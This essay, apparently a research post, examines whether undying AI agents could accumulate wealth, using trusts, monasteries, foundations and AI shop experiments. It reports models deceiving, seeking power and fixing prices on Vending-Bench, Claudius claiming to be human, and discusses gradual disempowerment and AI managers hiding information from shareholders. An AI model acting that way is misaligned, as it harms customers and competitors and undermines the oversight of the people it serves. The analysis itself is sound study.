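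"AI does not die" can therefore mean that a model stays stored, running or competitive. A model is stored if a copy of its weights exists. It is running if someone also supplies the computers it needs to act. It is competitive if it can earn at least the cost of those computers while newer models offer the same services.

Claude Opus 3 is still running but no longer competes with the best models. It had lost the top place on Epoch's index by June 2024, and Anthropic retired it in January 2026. But Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it, partly because many users and researchers are fond of it. The model stays in use because Anthropic made an exception, which it has not promised to do for other models.

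A model that is only stored cannot work, trade or invest, so it could survive intact on a disk for a thousand years without earning anything. Its storage also depends on other people. If Anthropic faced the same risk of disappearing as the companies Daepp and colleagues studied, it would have about an even chance of lasting another decade. It might disappear through a merger, and the buyer might not keep the weights. Copies held by others would reduce this risk, but they would not give the model an income.

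### Upgrades and index funds

However, an AI agent need not depend on one model forever. Anthropic recommends a replacement for each model it retires, so a customer who uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 can move to Claude Sonnet 5.5. An agent could also switch models and keep its memory, instructions and investments, much as a company keeps its buildings when its staff change. If the memory and instructions are ordinary text, the new model can read them. The agent would then be easier to renew than the tangled systems Hanson describes, although the new model might not pursue quite the same goals.

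Upgrading to a new model protects an agent from obsolescence, but it doesn't give the agent a lead if its rivals can buy the same model. Competition would push down the profits from whatever the new model does well. The agent could gain on its rivals only if it had something they lacked, such as a better model of its own or a greater willingness to save.

An agent does not need to be competitive to save. It could put its money in an index fund, whose holdings change as some companies shrink and others grow. When one company buys another, the fund receives its share of the price, and when a company goes bankrupt, the fund loses only a small share of its value. The ten-year half-life of a listed company therefore does not apply to an investor who owns a little of all of them. An old AI model or even a very simple program could manage such an investment.

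The investor does not need to pick or build the best company, but must still save more than other owners to gain on them. Suppose that shares return a steady 5% a year, an agent reinvests everything, and the other owners spend enough that their holdings grow by only 2%. If the agent starts with a millionth of the market, it will own half of it after about 480 years. If the other owners also reinvest everything, its share will never grow. In Hanson's world of competing immortals, many might be just as patient, in which case patience would give none of them an advantage.

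An index fund also misses the gains that founders and early investors make before a company lists its shares, because it can't buy the company until then. This gap is serious because, as Patel observes, a few firms account for most of the value created over the past century. If the next such firms stayed private for most of their growth, an index investor could fall behind the economy even while matching the stock market exactly.

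Index investing would also have solved much of the problem for human trusts if they could have done it earlier. Before taxes and fees, a trust that buys an index fund today earns the same return as an AI agent that buys the same fund. Both also need other people to recognise that they own the shares.

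## The view that governments and other people set the limits

An owner keeps shares or land only while courts and officials enforce the claim, and the people who run a state can stop enforcing it or take the property themselves. On this view, outsiders restrained large, long-lived institutions, and would have done so even if none of their members had died or stolen anything. If so, undying AI agents would face the same limit unless they could also escape government control.

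### Monks, a merchant and a rule about the future

In medieval England, a lord profited when a tenant died. He collected a payment from the heir, controlled the land for some years if the heir was a child, and got the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so its lord received none of this. In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand") forbade gifts of land to religious bodies. The Crown was soon selling licences for exceptions, so in practice the law worked more like a tax on growth than a ban.

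Henry VIII went much further. In 1535 his commissioners surveyed the Church's income and found that the monasteries received well over £100,000 a year, which rivalled the Crown's regular revenue. In 1536 Parliament closed the houses with incomes below £200 a year, and the last of the larger ones surrendered in 1540. By the time Henry died in 1547, the Crown had sold or given away more than half the monastic land, largely to pay for wars.

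The seizure ended monastic wealth in England, but it can't explain why the monasteries, some of them many centuries old, had not grown richer before then. Something slower, such as licence fees or their own spending, must have held them back.

Parliament acted against trusts before there was a vast fortune to take. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker who died in 1797, left about £600,000 in trust. His trustees had to reinvest all the income until the last of nine sons and grandsons had died, then divide the fund among the eldest male descendants of his three sons. According to the Scottish Law Commission, the lowest projection in the court report was that the fund would grow to over £19 million after 70 years at 5% interest.

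Thellusson's family challenged the will and lost. But Lord Loughborough, the judge who reluctantly upheld it in 1799, brought in a bill to prevent others like it. He told Parliament that several lawyers already had instructions to draw up similar wills, and another supporter warned that one person with so much property could endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3. It became the Accumulations Act 1800, which let a founder direct trustees to reinvest income only for limited periods, such as the founder's own life or the 21 years after the founder's death.

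The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which stayed free to grow. At 5% a year it would have reached about £10.7 million by 1856, when the last of the nine died, but it held little more than half a million. The litigation lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. Even if the lawyers had taken the full £150,000 on the first day, the trust would have lost only about £2.7 million, including interest.

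The rest of the shortfall came from low returns and from income that never reached the fund. Lord Brougham said in 1831 that the estate had brought in almost £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, a return closer to 3% than 5%. Reinvesting that income for 33 years should still have more than doubled the fund, yet Brougham put its value at under £500,000. He mockingly praised the Court of Chancery, which was administering the fund, for making it harmless. Other people did stop this fortune from growing, but they were relatives, lawyers and court officials rather than a government that wanted the money.

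A founder who wanted to tie up property for ever also had to avoid the rule against perpetuities. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, traces it to an English case of 1682. Under the rule, a future claim on property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the founder created it. A man could leave land to his daughter for life and then to her first child to reach 21, because any child of hers who reached that age would do so within 21 years of her death, but he could not leave it to whoever headed the family in 200 years' time. In practice the rule limited private trusts to roughly a century.

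These two rules probably did less to prevent vast fortunes than the people who made them believed. If they had been what kept trusts small, trusts outside them should have become enormous. Charitable trusts are exempt from both, as Sitkoff notes, but Franklin's two funds grew more slowly than the economy. South Africa never had either rule, and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that the country did not appear to have suffered. In Scotland, founders faced no fixed limit on reinvesting the income from land until 1848.

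Sitkoff thinks the fear was misplaced from the start, because a trust could gather a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperformed all other investments. This is too strong, because a trust can also gain by saving more than other owners do. But Sitkoff is right that fees, taxes and court supervision can easily use up that advantage, as they did in Thellusson's case.

### American states repeal the rule

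In the United States the rule against perpetuities has been disappearing since 1986, when Congress changed the taxes on gifts and inheritances. By 2005 a donor could put up to $1.5 million into a trust at death without paying these taxes. The trust could then support successive generations, still tax-free, for as long as state law allowed it to exist. A state that abolished the rule could therefore offer rich families a permanent exemption from these taxes.

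Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) report in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* that by the end of 2004, twenty states had repealed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last. They estimate that about $100 billion had flowed into these states by 2003, around a tenth of all reported trust assets. The money went only to states that also did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. Local bankers and trust lawyers, who earn fees from the business, had lobbied for repeal.

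States have continued to loosen their limits on how long trusts can last. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* counted 28 states that allowed trusts to last for ever or nearly so. Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?* reports that Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 in May 2025. Outside the United States, Manitoba abolished its limits in 1983 and Jersey did so in 2006, while England adopted a single period of 125 years in 2009.

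The repeals show that this limit lasts only while lawmakers want it. Because of them, most perpetual family trusts are less than 40 years old, which is too young for us to learn much from them.

Judges could bring the limit back in some states without any new law. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, nine state constitutions ban "perpetuities", and five of those states also have laws meant to allow perpetual trusts. Horowitz and Sitkoff argue in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* that courts in these states must refuse to recognise such trusts, because they do the same job as the entail, an old device for keeping land in one family line. Cronan (2023) recalls in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that holders of entailed land could turn it into ordinary property through a legal procedure called a common recovery. Founders who wanted permanence therefore had to contend with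 their heirs as well as with Parliament.

### When governments take the money

An undying owner seems to be in most danger when officials can easily see its wealth, few people would defend it, and the government needs money. The English monasteries met all three conditions. Their land was impossible to hide, and the Crown learned its value from a survey in 1535. They did have some defenders, and many thousands of people in the north rebelled in 1536, partly over the closures, but the Crown put the rebellion down. The people who bought the land then had strong reason to oppose its return, and Mary I had to let them keep it when she restored Catholicism in the 1550s.

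Modern perpetual trusts are in nearly the opposite position. Outsiders know little about what they own, and bankers and lawyers profit from them. A state that attracted them gained business from the rest of the country, while the federal government bore much of the loss in tax revenue.

The Thellusson Act fits this pattern less well, because the government gained no money from it. Its supporters seem to have worried more about power. Thellusson had told his trustees to buy land, and land brought political influence, so established landowners could imagine bankers' families displacing them. An AI agent might provoke the same fear long before it had enough wealth to be worth seizing.

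In some ways AI agents would be more exposed than any of these institutions. Like companies, they cannot vote, but a company has workers and shareholders who can, and an ownerless AI agent might have neither. AI agents also run on machines that need electricity, so officials who could not find an agent's money might still be able to find the data centre and cut its power.

An AI agent would have no relatives to campaign for it, but Thellusson's trust suggests that this could be an advantage, since his relatives spent years trying to break the trust. An agent without heirs would have fewer people with a legal claim to its fortune, and it could pay people to defend it. The bankers who lobbied for perpetual trusts were unrelated to the founders but earned fees.

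AI agents might also be less exposed because their wealth could move quickly. An investor can sell shares in one country and buy them in another within a day, whereas a monastery could not move its fields abroad. American states competed for trust money by offering better terms, and countries might compete for AI agents' money in the same way. This protection works only if at least one attractive country stays outside any agreement to tax or seize the assets, and if somebody there can hold title for the agent.

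A government might also spare an AI agent whose services it could not replace. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because they feared the effects of letting them fail. But the Crown closed the monasteries even though they cared for the sick and the poor. Officials who obtained an AI agent's weights might be able to take its money and still run the same model for their own purposes. Being useful would protect the agent only if it could keep its weights from officials, or if the seized copy would not work for them.

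### Runciman on states and corporations

The political theorist David Runciman argues that the modern world already has artificial agents that need never die, and that states are the strongest of them. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, he and Lewis discuss his book *The Handover*, which traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes. In 1651 Hobbes described the state as an "automaton", a machine made of people that would make decisions and outlast all of them. Runciman sees corporations as a later machine of the same kind. States and corporations live longer than humans and can carry out plans too complex for any individual.

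Runciman infers that power over AI will lie mainly with states and corporations. He thinks a brilliant inventor can't take over anything without a corporate structure, and that an AI system would cause a catastrophe only because people had lost control of the political and economic machines around it. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Smith says that Runciman regards states and corporations as our best means of restraining AI. Smith himself thinks that, the way they now operate, neither is likely to contain it.

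Even the richest companies still lack the armies and currencies that states have. Runciman says the US Treasury quickly killed Libra, a currency Mark Zuckerberg planned. The East India Company did have an army, and for a time it ruled much of India, but it too lost to a stronger state. The British government took over its territories and troops in 1858, after a rebellion, and the company was gone by 1874.

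This explains fairly well why no corporation owns the world. It predicts less about AI agents, because a state is strong only if somebody collects its taxes, staffs its offices and fights for it. If AI systems did that work, they would be part of the state that Runciman expects to restrain them.

### What happens when owners no longer need people

In an early essay on machine intelligence and capital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano began with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Owners who invest everything gain wealth faster than owners who spend, until the most patient owners hold nearly all of it. After that, everyone's share stays fixed.

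The real world has not worked like this. Christiano's main explanation is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. A cotton magnate could own every mill in a town, but he still had to pay the workers, who could save their wages, leave or start a rival firm.

Cheap machine intelligence could remove this obstacle. If machines did nearly all useful work, wages might fall below what a person needs to live, and wealth would consist of machines, land and ideas, which owners can control. Christiano therefore thought the naive model might come true, and that whoever held resources at the start, including machines with values alien to ours, might keep them. He called the idea plausible but "very far from certain".

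The model assumes that owners keep what they produce, so it leaves out the possibility that a king who needs money will take it. But the change that removes the need for workers might also weaken the governments and voters who could otherwise interfere.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight in armies, and needed most of them to obey the law without constant force. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had to offer schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police and troops who will obey.

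AI could supply the revenue, security and administration that governments now need people to provide. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, a government could live on taxes from AI profits. It could hand surveillance and the army to AI, as Finnveden and colleagues also suggest, and officials could rely on AI to draft and administer laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring voters.

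This could happen without a sudden takeover. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fear a rival that uses machines. The firms that gain can also spend their profits to influence politics and public opinion. The people who might tax an AI fortune would therefore lose income and influence as it grew.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a good reason to doubt that governments would take AI fortunes to benefit ordinary people, but much less reason to doubt that they would take them at all. Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their wealth without any demand from voters. A ruler who no longer needed citizens might still want money, and AI police and soldiers would make it easier to collect.

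The history of oil also suggests that governments don't always defer to the companies that provide their income. Mexico seized foreign oil companies' assets in 1938, and Saudi Arabia had bought out the American owners of its main oil company by 1980. Both governments wanted control because oil was so valuable. But AI agents, unlike oil fields, could bargain, refuse to work or advise the minister who is deciding what to do with them. Governments would therefore be least able to check AI owners if they relied on the same AI agents to enforce their decisions.

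*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will progress without interruption while humans lose influence. But people may react before the process is complete. Voters who still have jobs, and governments that still depend on them, could tax AI fortunes or restrict AI agents' right to hold property, though they would have to do so while they still had the power.

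### Would voters take it back?

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it "pretty likely" that governments and other people would still set limits. It responds to a prediction that those who are rich when AI takes over all work will stay rich forever. If several AI companies balance one another, or the government itself controls powerful AI, nobody may be able to overthrow the government, and elections would still matter. People now tolerate great fortunes partly because capitalism makes the economy grow. They might be less generous towards immortal plutocrats who did no work, and presumably no more generous towards an AI agent that had no vote.

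The tax could work gradually. If an AI agent earns 5% a year, spends nothing, and lives in an economy that grows at 2%, any annual tax above 3% of its wealth will shrink its share. A 5% tax would keep its wealth constant, and its share would halve about every 35 years. The required rate depends on the gap between the agent's return and the economy's growth, so faster growth alone would not make the tax ineffective.

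But the same post acknowledges that campaigns for a wealth tax have been losing, and that cheap AI labour would remove one of the main reasons rich countries redistribute. If voters can't pass such a tax while employers still need them, they may find it harder later. The optimistic case therefore depends on public opinion changing before the public loses too much of its influence.

In an online argument about whether owning capital will protect people from AI, one participant asked how much of its wealth the French nobility kept after the Revolution, and how much territory chimpanzees had kept over the past 20,000 years. Another replied that revolutionaries had taken the nobles' property by force, as AI might do in a violent takeover, but was more worried that a few people would make laws and finance so complicated that everyone else would lose their property through due process.

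The French Revolution suggests that an undying owner may recover less from a seizure than a mortal family does. The revolutionaries took the Church's land in 1789 and later that of nobles who had fled. In 1801 the Pope agreed that the buyers could keep the Church's land, and the Church never got it back. In 1825 the restored monarchy compensated the nobles' families with bonds that had a face value of nearly a billion francs. The nobles had heirs who returned to power, which the monasteries could not have.

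The chimpanzee comparison illustrates a different outcome, in which AI agents become so much stronger than humans that humans can no longer tax them. Even if AI systems remain obedient, it matters whom they obey. The post on Astral Codex Ten suggests that governments should check the documents in which companies describe how their AI models should behave. If a company used those documents to instruct its model to side with it against the government, voters could pass a tax, but the AI systems collecting it could still obey the people who owed it.

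## Whether AI agents can do without human managers

Founders face a similar problem because the people who manage their money after they die may serve themselves. These managers draw salaries, and some hire relatives or buy from their own companies. Many are too cautious, because they may lose their jobs if an investment fails but gain little if it succeeds. They may also give the money to causes the founder would have disliked. An AI manager would need no salary and might have no interests of its own, so in principle it could avoid all of these agency costs.

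### When a foundation's last donor dies

Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, measured some of these costs in American charitable foundations. The Foundation Directory, a reference book published about every three years, lists each large foundation's donors and notes which are alive. Galle used it to follow more than 6,000 foundations between 1960 and 1998. Foundations whose donors have died tend to be older and may differ in other ways, so Galle compared each foundation with itself before and after its last donor died. The timing of a death is close to random, so if spending changes suddenly at that point, it is probably because the donor is no longer watching.

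When the last donor died, the overhead ratio, which is the share of spending that goes on salaries and administration instead of grants, rose by about 12%, or 2 percentage points from an average of 16.5%. The payout rate, which is grants as a share of assets, fell by about 7%, or 0.6 points from an average of 9.1%. Payouts then kept falling to roughly the 5% that the law requires, though Galle can't show that the donor's death caused this later decline.

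The overhead result is more secure than the payout result. When Galle added data from tax returns, the estimated rise in overhead was about 23%, but the estimated fall in payouts was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Galle also looked at foundations that went from two living donors to one, where a donor was still watching. Neither overhead nor payouts clearly changed, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

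There are other possible explanations. Donors may have worked for their foundations unpaid, so overhead rose when the foundation had to pay a replacement. But overhead also rose at foundations that already paid their officers. Living donors might also spend freely because they can add more money later, but then payouts should fall as donors approach death, and they rose. Some donors may like overhead, since it can pay salaries to their children. However, *Valuing the Right to Sue* (Galle 2017) found that foundations spent a smaller share on administration when donors gained the right to sue them.

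The donors lost something to these managers, but the managers probably did not make the foundations poorer. Before the last donor's death, grants of 9.1% of assets and an overhead ratio of 16.5% imply total spending of about 10.9% of assets a year, compared with about 10.4% afterward. The foundation's wealth would then grow about half a percentage point faster each year, or shrink that much more slowly. An AI manager that followed a generous donor's wishes would leave the foundation with less money than the self-interested humans did.

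On these averages, overhead comes to about 1.8% of assets a year, and an AI manager might save much of it. But some of that money pays for choosing and supervising grants, which a fund that only wanted to grow would not need. Such a fund could already invest in an index fund for a few hundredths of a percent a year. It could lose much more to excessive caution than to salaries, and Galle's two measures do not capture that loss. After a century, a fund that earns 4% a year will have about 38% as much money as one that earns 5%.

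Departure from the founder's wishes is harder to measure. Capital Research Center cites a survey by Ostrower of foundations whose donors had died. Among those with a planned closing date, 91% said following the donor's wishes was very important, compared with 65% of perpetual ones. The gap remained after Ostrower controlled for the foundations' age and size. But donors who care most about having their wishes followed may be more likely to choose a closing date, so the survey does not prove that being perpetual makes a foundation less loyal to its donor.

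### Decisions, signatures and repairs

Institutions depend on people to make decisions, to sign contracts and answer for them in court, and to keep buildings and machines working. Replacing human managers with AI agents removes only the need for people to make decisions.

According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a shop in San Francisco. Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude model, manages two human employees. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so the company has committed to $270,000 in rent whatever Luna earns. Even if Luna never made a bad decision, the landlord would want a person or company it could sue for unpaid rent.

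People also still do physical work for AI agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, but can pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

### AI agents in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell and set the prices, and it could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour for physical work, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

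Claudius lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius bought them in quantity and sold them at a loss. After someone pointed out that nearly all the customers were receiving an employee discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days. It also spent part of two days claiming to be human, and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer.

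Some of this was easy to fix. Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), covers a longer trial that used newer models and expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare.

Adding an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, helped much less. It cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.

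Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the agents. Futurism reports that the newsroom's shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A profitable month among friendly customers is therefore weak evidence that an agent could protect a large fortune, because people would have more to gain from deceiving it.

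Later models have done much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The model starts each run with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The table shows the leading models in September 2026.

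| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra ended with 31 times the money it started with, but it could not repeat this every year. One vending machine has a limited number of customers, so investing more money in it soon stops being useful. The test measures how well a model runs a small business, and is only weak evidence of whether it could keep finding good investments for a growing fortune.

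Competing models have also created legal risks that a careful human manager would avoid. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run rival vending machines on the same simulated street and let the models email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real companies that fix prices can face heavy fines, and their managers can go to prison.

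These results are weak evidence about survival over centuries, because five one-year runs cover only five years. Even if no run ended in bankruptcy, we could not rule out a 45% annual risk of bankruptcy, since five agents facing that risk would all survive about one time in twenty. Andon Labs would need about 600 simulated years without a bankruptcy to show, with the same confidence, that the annual risk was below 0.5%. It could run those years in parallel, but every copy would face the same programmed problems, and a rare event left out of the simulation could still ruin them all.

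The experiments are better evidence about competence. Anthropic's shop went from losing money to mostly avoiding losses within a year, and Astra leads the older models in the table by a fairly large margin. Poor business decisions by today's agents are therefore a bad reason to expect human managers to remain necessary.

### Hardware without people

Even an AI that managed perfectly would need working computers. To be self-sufficient, it would have to maintain and expand its own hardware without people. That would require robots that could repair power stations, data centres and each other, as well as mines, refineries and factories to replace whatever wore out. Chips would be especially difficult to make, because the machines that print the most advanced ones come from the Dutch company ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

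*Ascended Economy?* imagines a very simple economy with two companies. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each buys what the other sells, so they could keep growing even if nobody else wanted robots or steel. This leaves out energy, chips and spare parts, and the post acknowledges that a real economy would be far more complicated. It also suggests that such a loop would arise only by accident, because companies exist to satisfy human demand and a rich person would have little reason to pay to create the loop.

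An AI agent bent on accumulation might have a reason to build a self-sufficient industry, which would protect it from strikes and blockades. But an industry that made 99% of its own parts would still stop when it ran out of the other 1%.

Stockpiling servers would help for a while. Suppose an agent needs 100 servers to operate, buys 10,000, and loses 10% of the remaining servers each year. It will have enough for about 44 years. If it buys 100,000 instead, the supply will last only about 22 years longer. Servers in storage might fail more slowly, but a stockpile that must last for centuries would still need factories to renew it.

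An agent does not need to be self-sufficient to grow rich in an economy that still contains people. Most companies buy their chips and electricity from others, and an AI agent with money could do the same. Depending on human workers would raise its costs, particularly if a scarce supplier could charge high prices, but would not by itself stop the agent from accumulating wealth. Self-sufficiency matters when people refuse to trade with the agent, a government forbids them to, or no people are left to hire.

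### Patel's automated firm

The most optimistic case for AI managers is Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a future Google in which AI does every job. Copies of one AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, so the same mind can review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central version learns from everything the copies see. Patel argues that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, because every employee would pursue only Google's profits. He gave only a 25% chance to firms roughly resembling this sketch.

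Copies of an AI agent may have no reason to cheat one another and still make the same mistakes. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to both running on the same underlying model. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad deals, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when their blind spots are identical. A firm could use another company's model as its second reviewer, but it would then lose some of the unity that makes Patel's firm attractive.

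Patel himself identifies a more serious problem in a footnote. The AI managers would know everything about the firm while its shareholders would know as little as they do now, which would worsen the principal-agent problem between them. A human chief executive who wants to hide something has to worry that one of thousands of employees will reveal it. If all the employees are copies of the chief executive, shareholders lose those potential informants.

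Patel expects profits and losses to keep automated firms in touch with reality. Profits and losses would reveal a manager who made bad products, but they are a weaker check on one who made good products and then kept or diverted part of the gains. Shareholders can sell their shares or replace the board. Galle studied funds whose founders had died, where nobody has quite the same interest in checking on the managers. AI managers would not want a comfortable job as foundation staff might, but the company that made them could have many reasons to influence what they do.

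### The model supplier as the new manager

An AI agent that rents its model depends on the firm that trains, hosts and updates that model. The firm's charges are a running cost, much like a manager's salary, and its training decisions affect how the agent manages money. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals resulted from training the model to be helpful, which made it behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper. This training suited most of Anthropic's customers but cost the shop money.

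An update can also suddenly change how an AI manager behaves. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on the test than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Earlier versions had deceived others and sought power to make more money, but Andon Labs found no instances of this in Opus 4.8. It still joined price cartels, but less often.

Honesty may not be what reduced the profits, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, one of Andon Labs' robotics tests, where a willingness to fix prices would not help. The change is also not clearly bad for a long-lived owner. Avoiding cartels may reduce this year's profit but also reduce the risk of a ruinous prosecution later, and the benchmark measures only the final bank balance. Either way, Anthropic made the choice, and a business that upgraded would have had to accept it.

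If models continue to stay in service for one to two years, an agent's model would be replaced 50 to 100 times in a century. If each replacement carried a 1% chance of a ruinous change in how the agent managed money, its chance of avoiding such a change for the whole century would be between about 37% and 61%. A trust whose trustees each served for 20 years would change trustees only five times, and at the same risk per change, its chance of avoiding ruin would be 95%.

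This comparison is probably too harsh on AI. An agent could test a new model on thousands of past decisions and compare its answers with the old model's before trusting it with any money. A trust can't test a new trustee nearly as thoroughly. The agent could also go back to the old model if the supplier still offered it.

Competition between suppliers would also help. Galle notes that funders often control managers by releasing money in stages and withholding the next payment if the work is poor. An agent could similarly pay its supplier each month and switch to another if prices rose or results got worse. But if the agent's current model tested and chose its own replacement, the supplier might be able to train it to prefer the supplier's next product. And if only a few suppliers sold competitive models, the agent might have to choose between similar terms.

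The agent could avoid these problems by keeping its own copy of a model whose weights are publicly available. Nobody could then update or withdraw the model, although the agent would have to arrange its own computers and repairs. Falling behind newer models could ruin an agent that ran a business, but would hardly matter to one that only held an index fund. Independence from suppliers therefore has the fewest drawbacks for passive investors, who already had little to gain from replacing human managers.

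## What copying and merging would change

A trust can replace a trustee who dies, but not with an exact copy. The operator of an AI agent can run the same weights, memory and instructions on as many computers as it can afford. Two different agents might also merge into one new agent with an agreed combination of their aims. Together, these abilities could remove some of the limits that have kept human fortunes and organisations from growing larger, though neither makes an agent a better investor.

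### Dividing an estate

When several children inherit a family fortune, each gets only part of it. Halving an estate every 30 years shrinks it by an average of about 2.3% a year. If the fortune would otherwise outgrow the economy by one percentage point a year, each heir's share of the economy would instead shrink by about 1.3% a year.

*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) attacks the economist Thomas Piketty's prediction that inherited wealth will grow without end. It lists division as one of ten drains on family fortunes. The others include taxes, fees, bad investments, charity, lawsuits and spending. If each of the ten costs 1% a year, a family that earns 5% a year loses 5% overall, and its fortune halves about every 14 years. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but something clearly did slow the growth of rich families' wealth. Lebergott (1976) calculated that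 if the wealth of the richest 1% of American families in 1922 had earned 8% a year until 1953, they or their heirs would have owned 98% of all personal wealth. The top 1% actually owned 28%.

Arnott and colleagues expect each generation to roughly halve a fortune by dividing it among heirs. This assumes that heirs marry people with much less money. If the heirs to two equal fortunes marry and have two children, each child can inherit as much as each parent did.

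Arnott and colleagues also followed the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans and found that the families on it in a given year owned, on average, less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later. Dividing fortunes among heirs can produce part of this decline without destroying any wealth. In 2014, three heirs splitting $3 billion equally would each have missed the list's cut-off of about $1.5 billion, even though the family was as rich as before.

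*How Long do Wealth Shocks Persist?* (Clark and Cummins, 2025) provides better evidence on division, using English families that began before 1880. These couples did not use birth control, so the number of heirs was largely luck. Edward Cazalet died with £346,000 and left one son, who died with £652,000. Richard Pulteney died with £500,000, but the 12 children who outlived him left an average of only £27,000 each. Among the children of richer fathers, doubling the number of siblings who reached adulthood reduced each child's wealth at death by about 24%. Equal division alone would have reduced it by 50%, so heirs in large families must have made up part of the loss themselves.

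The estimated effect had disappeared by the great-grandchildren's generation, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that about half of it remained. Wealth in general lasted much longer and was still clearly correlated across six generations. Clark and Cummins conclude that rich families mainly pass on the habits and abilities that build wealth, and that the inherited money matters little in the long run. If they are right, heirs who closely resemble the founder can recover after the fortune is divided, and an exact copy of an AI agent would resemble its founder as closely as any heir could.

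An AI agent can avoid dividing its property among its copies if they all draw on one account. A thousand copies could then manage a single portfolio without owning any of it. This would be an advantage over a dynasty, but not over a monastery or a company, whose property also stays undivided when its members die.

If an agent's copies had separate claims to its money, they would divide its fortune as heirs divide an estate, and this could happen much faster. If every copy made another copy each year and gave it half its money, each would have less than a thousandth of the original fortune after ten years. A family that halves its estate every 30 years would take 300 years to reach the same point. An agent wouldn't have to share its money with its copies, but copies that cared about their own survival, as copied humans probably would, might insist on it.

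### Why companies stop growing

A company can also become too large to run well. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950. A head office reduces the number of conversations because each manager can report to it, but its staff then have more to read and decide. Employees also have their own aims. Some hide bad news, some expand their departments to gain status, and the company has to pay other people to watch them.

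The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved. As a company grows, it saves money by spreading fixed costs over more customers, but at some size coordination costs cancel the savings and the company stops growing.

A company would avoid nearly all the problems caused by conflicting aims if its workers were all AI agents loyal to its chief executive, or all copies of a single agent, as in Patel's automated firm. Dai therefore expects such companies to grow much larger than today's, and sees no reason why having one AI control the whole economy would not be most efficient. Some governments might notice this and put all of their country's industry under one AI, which could force others to do the same or fall behind.

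### Trade or merge

Agents that start with different aims could reach the same position by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares cooperation between two AI agents to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has more managers and employees with aims of their own.

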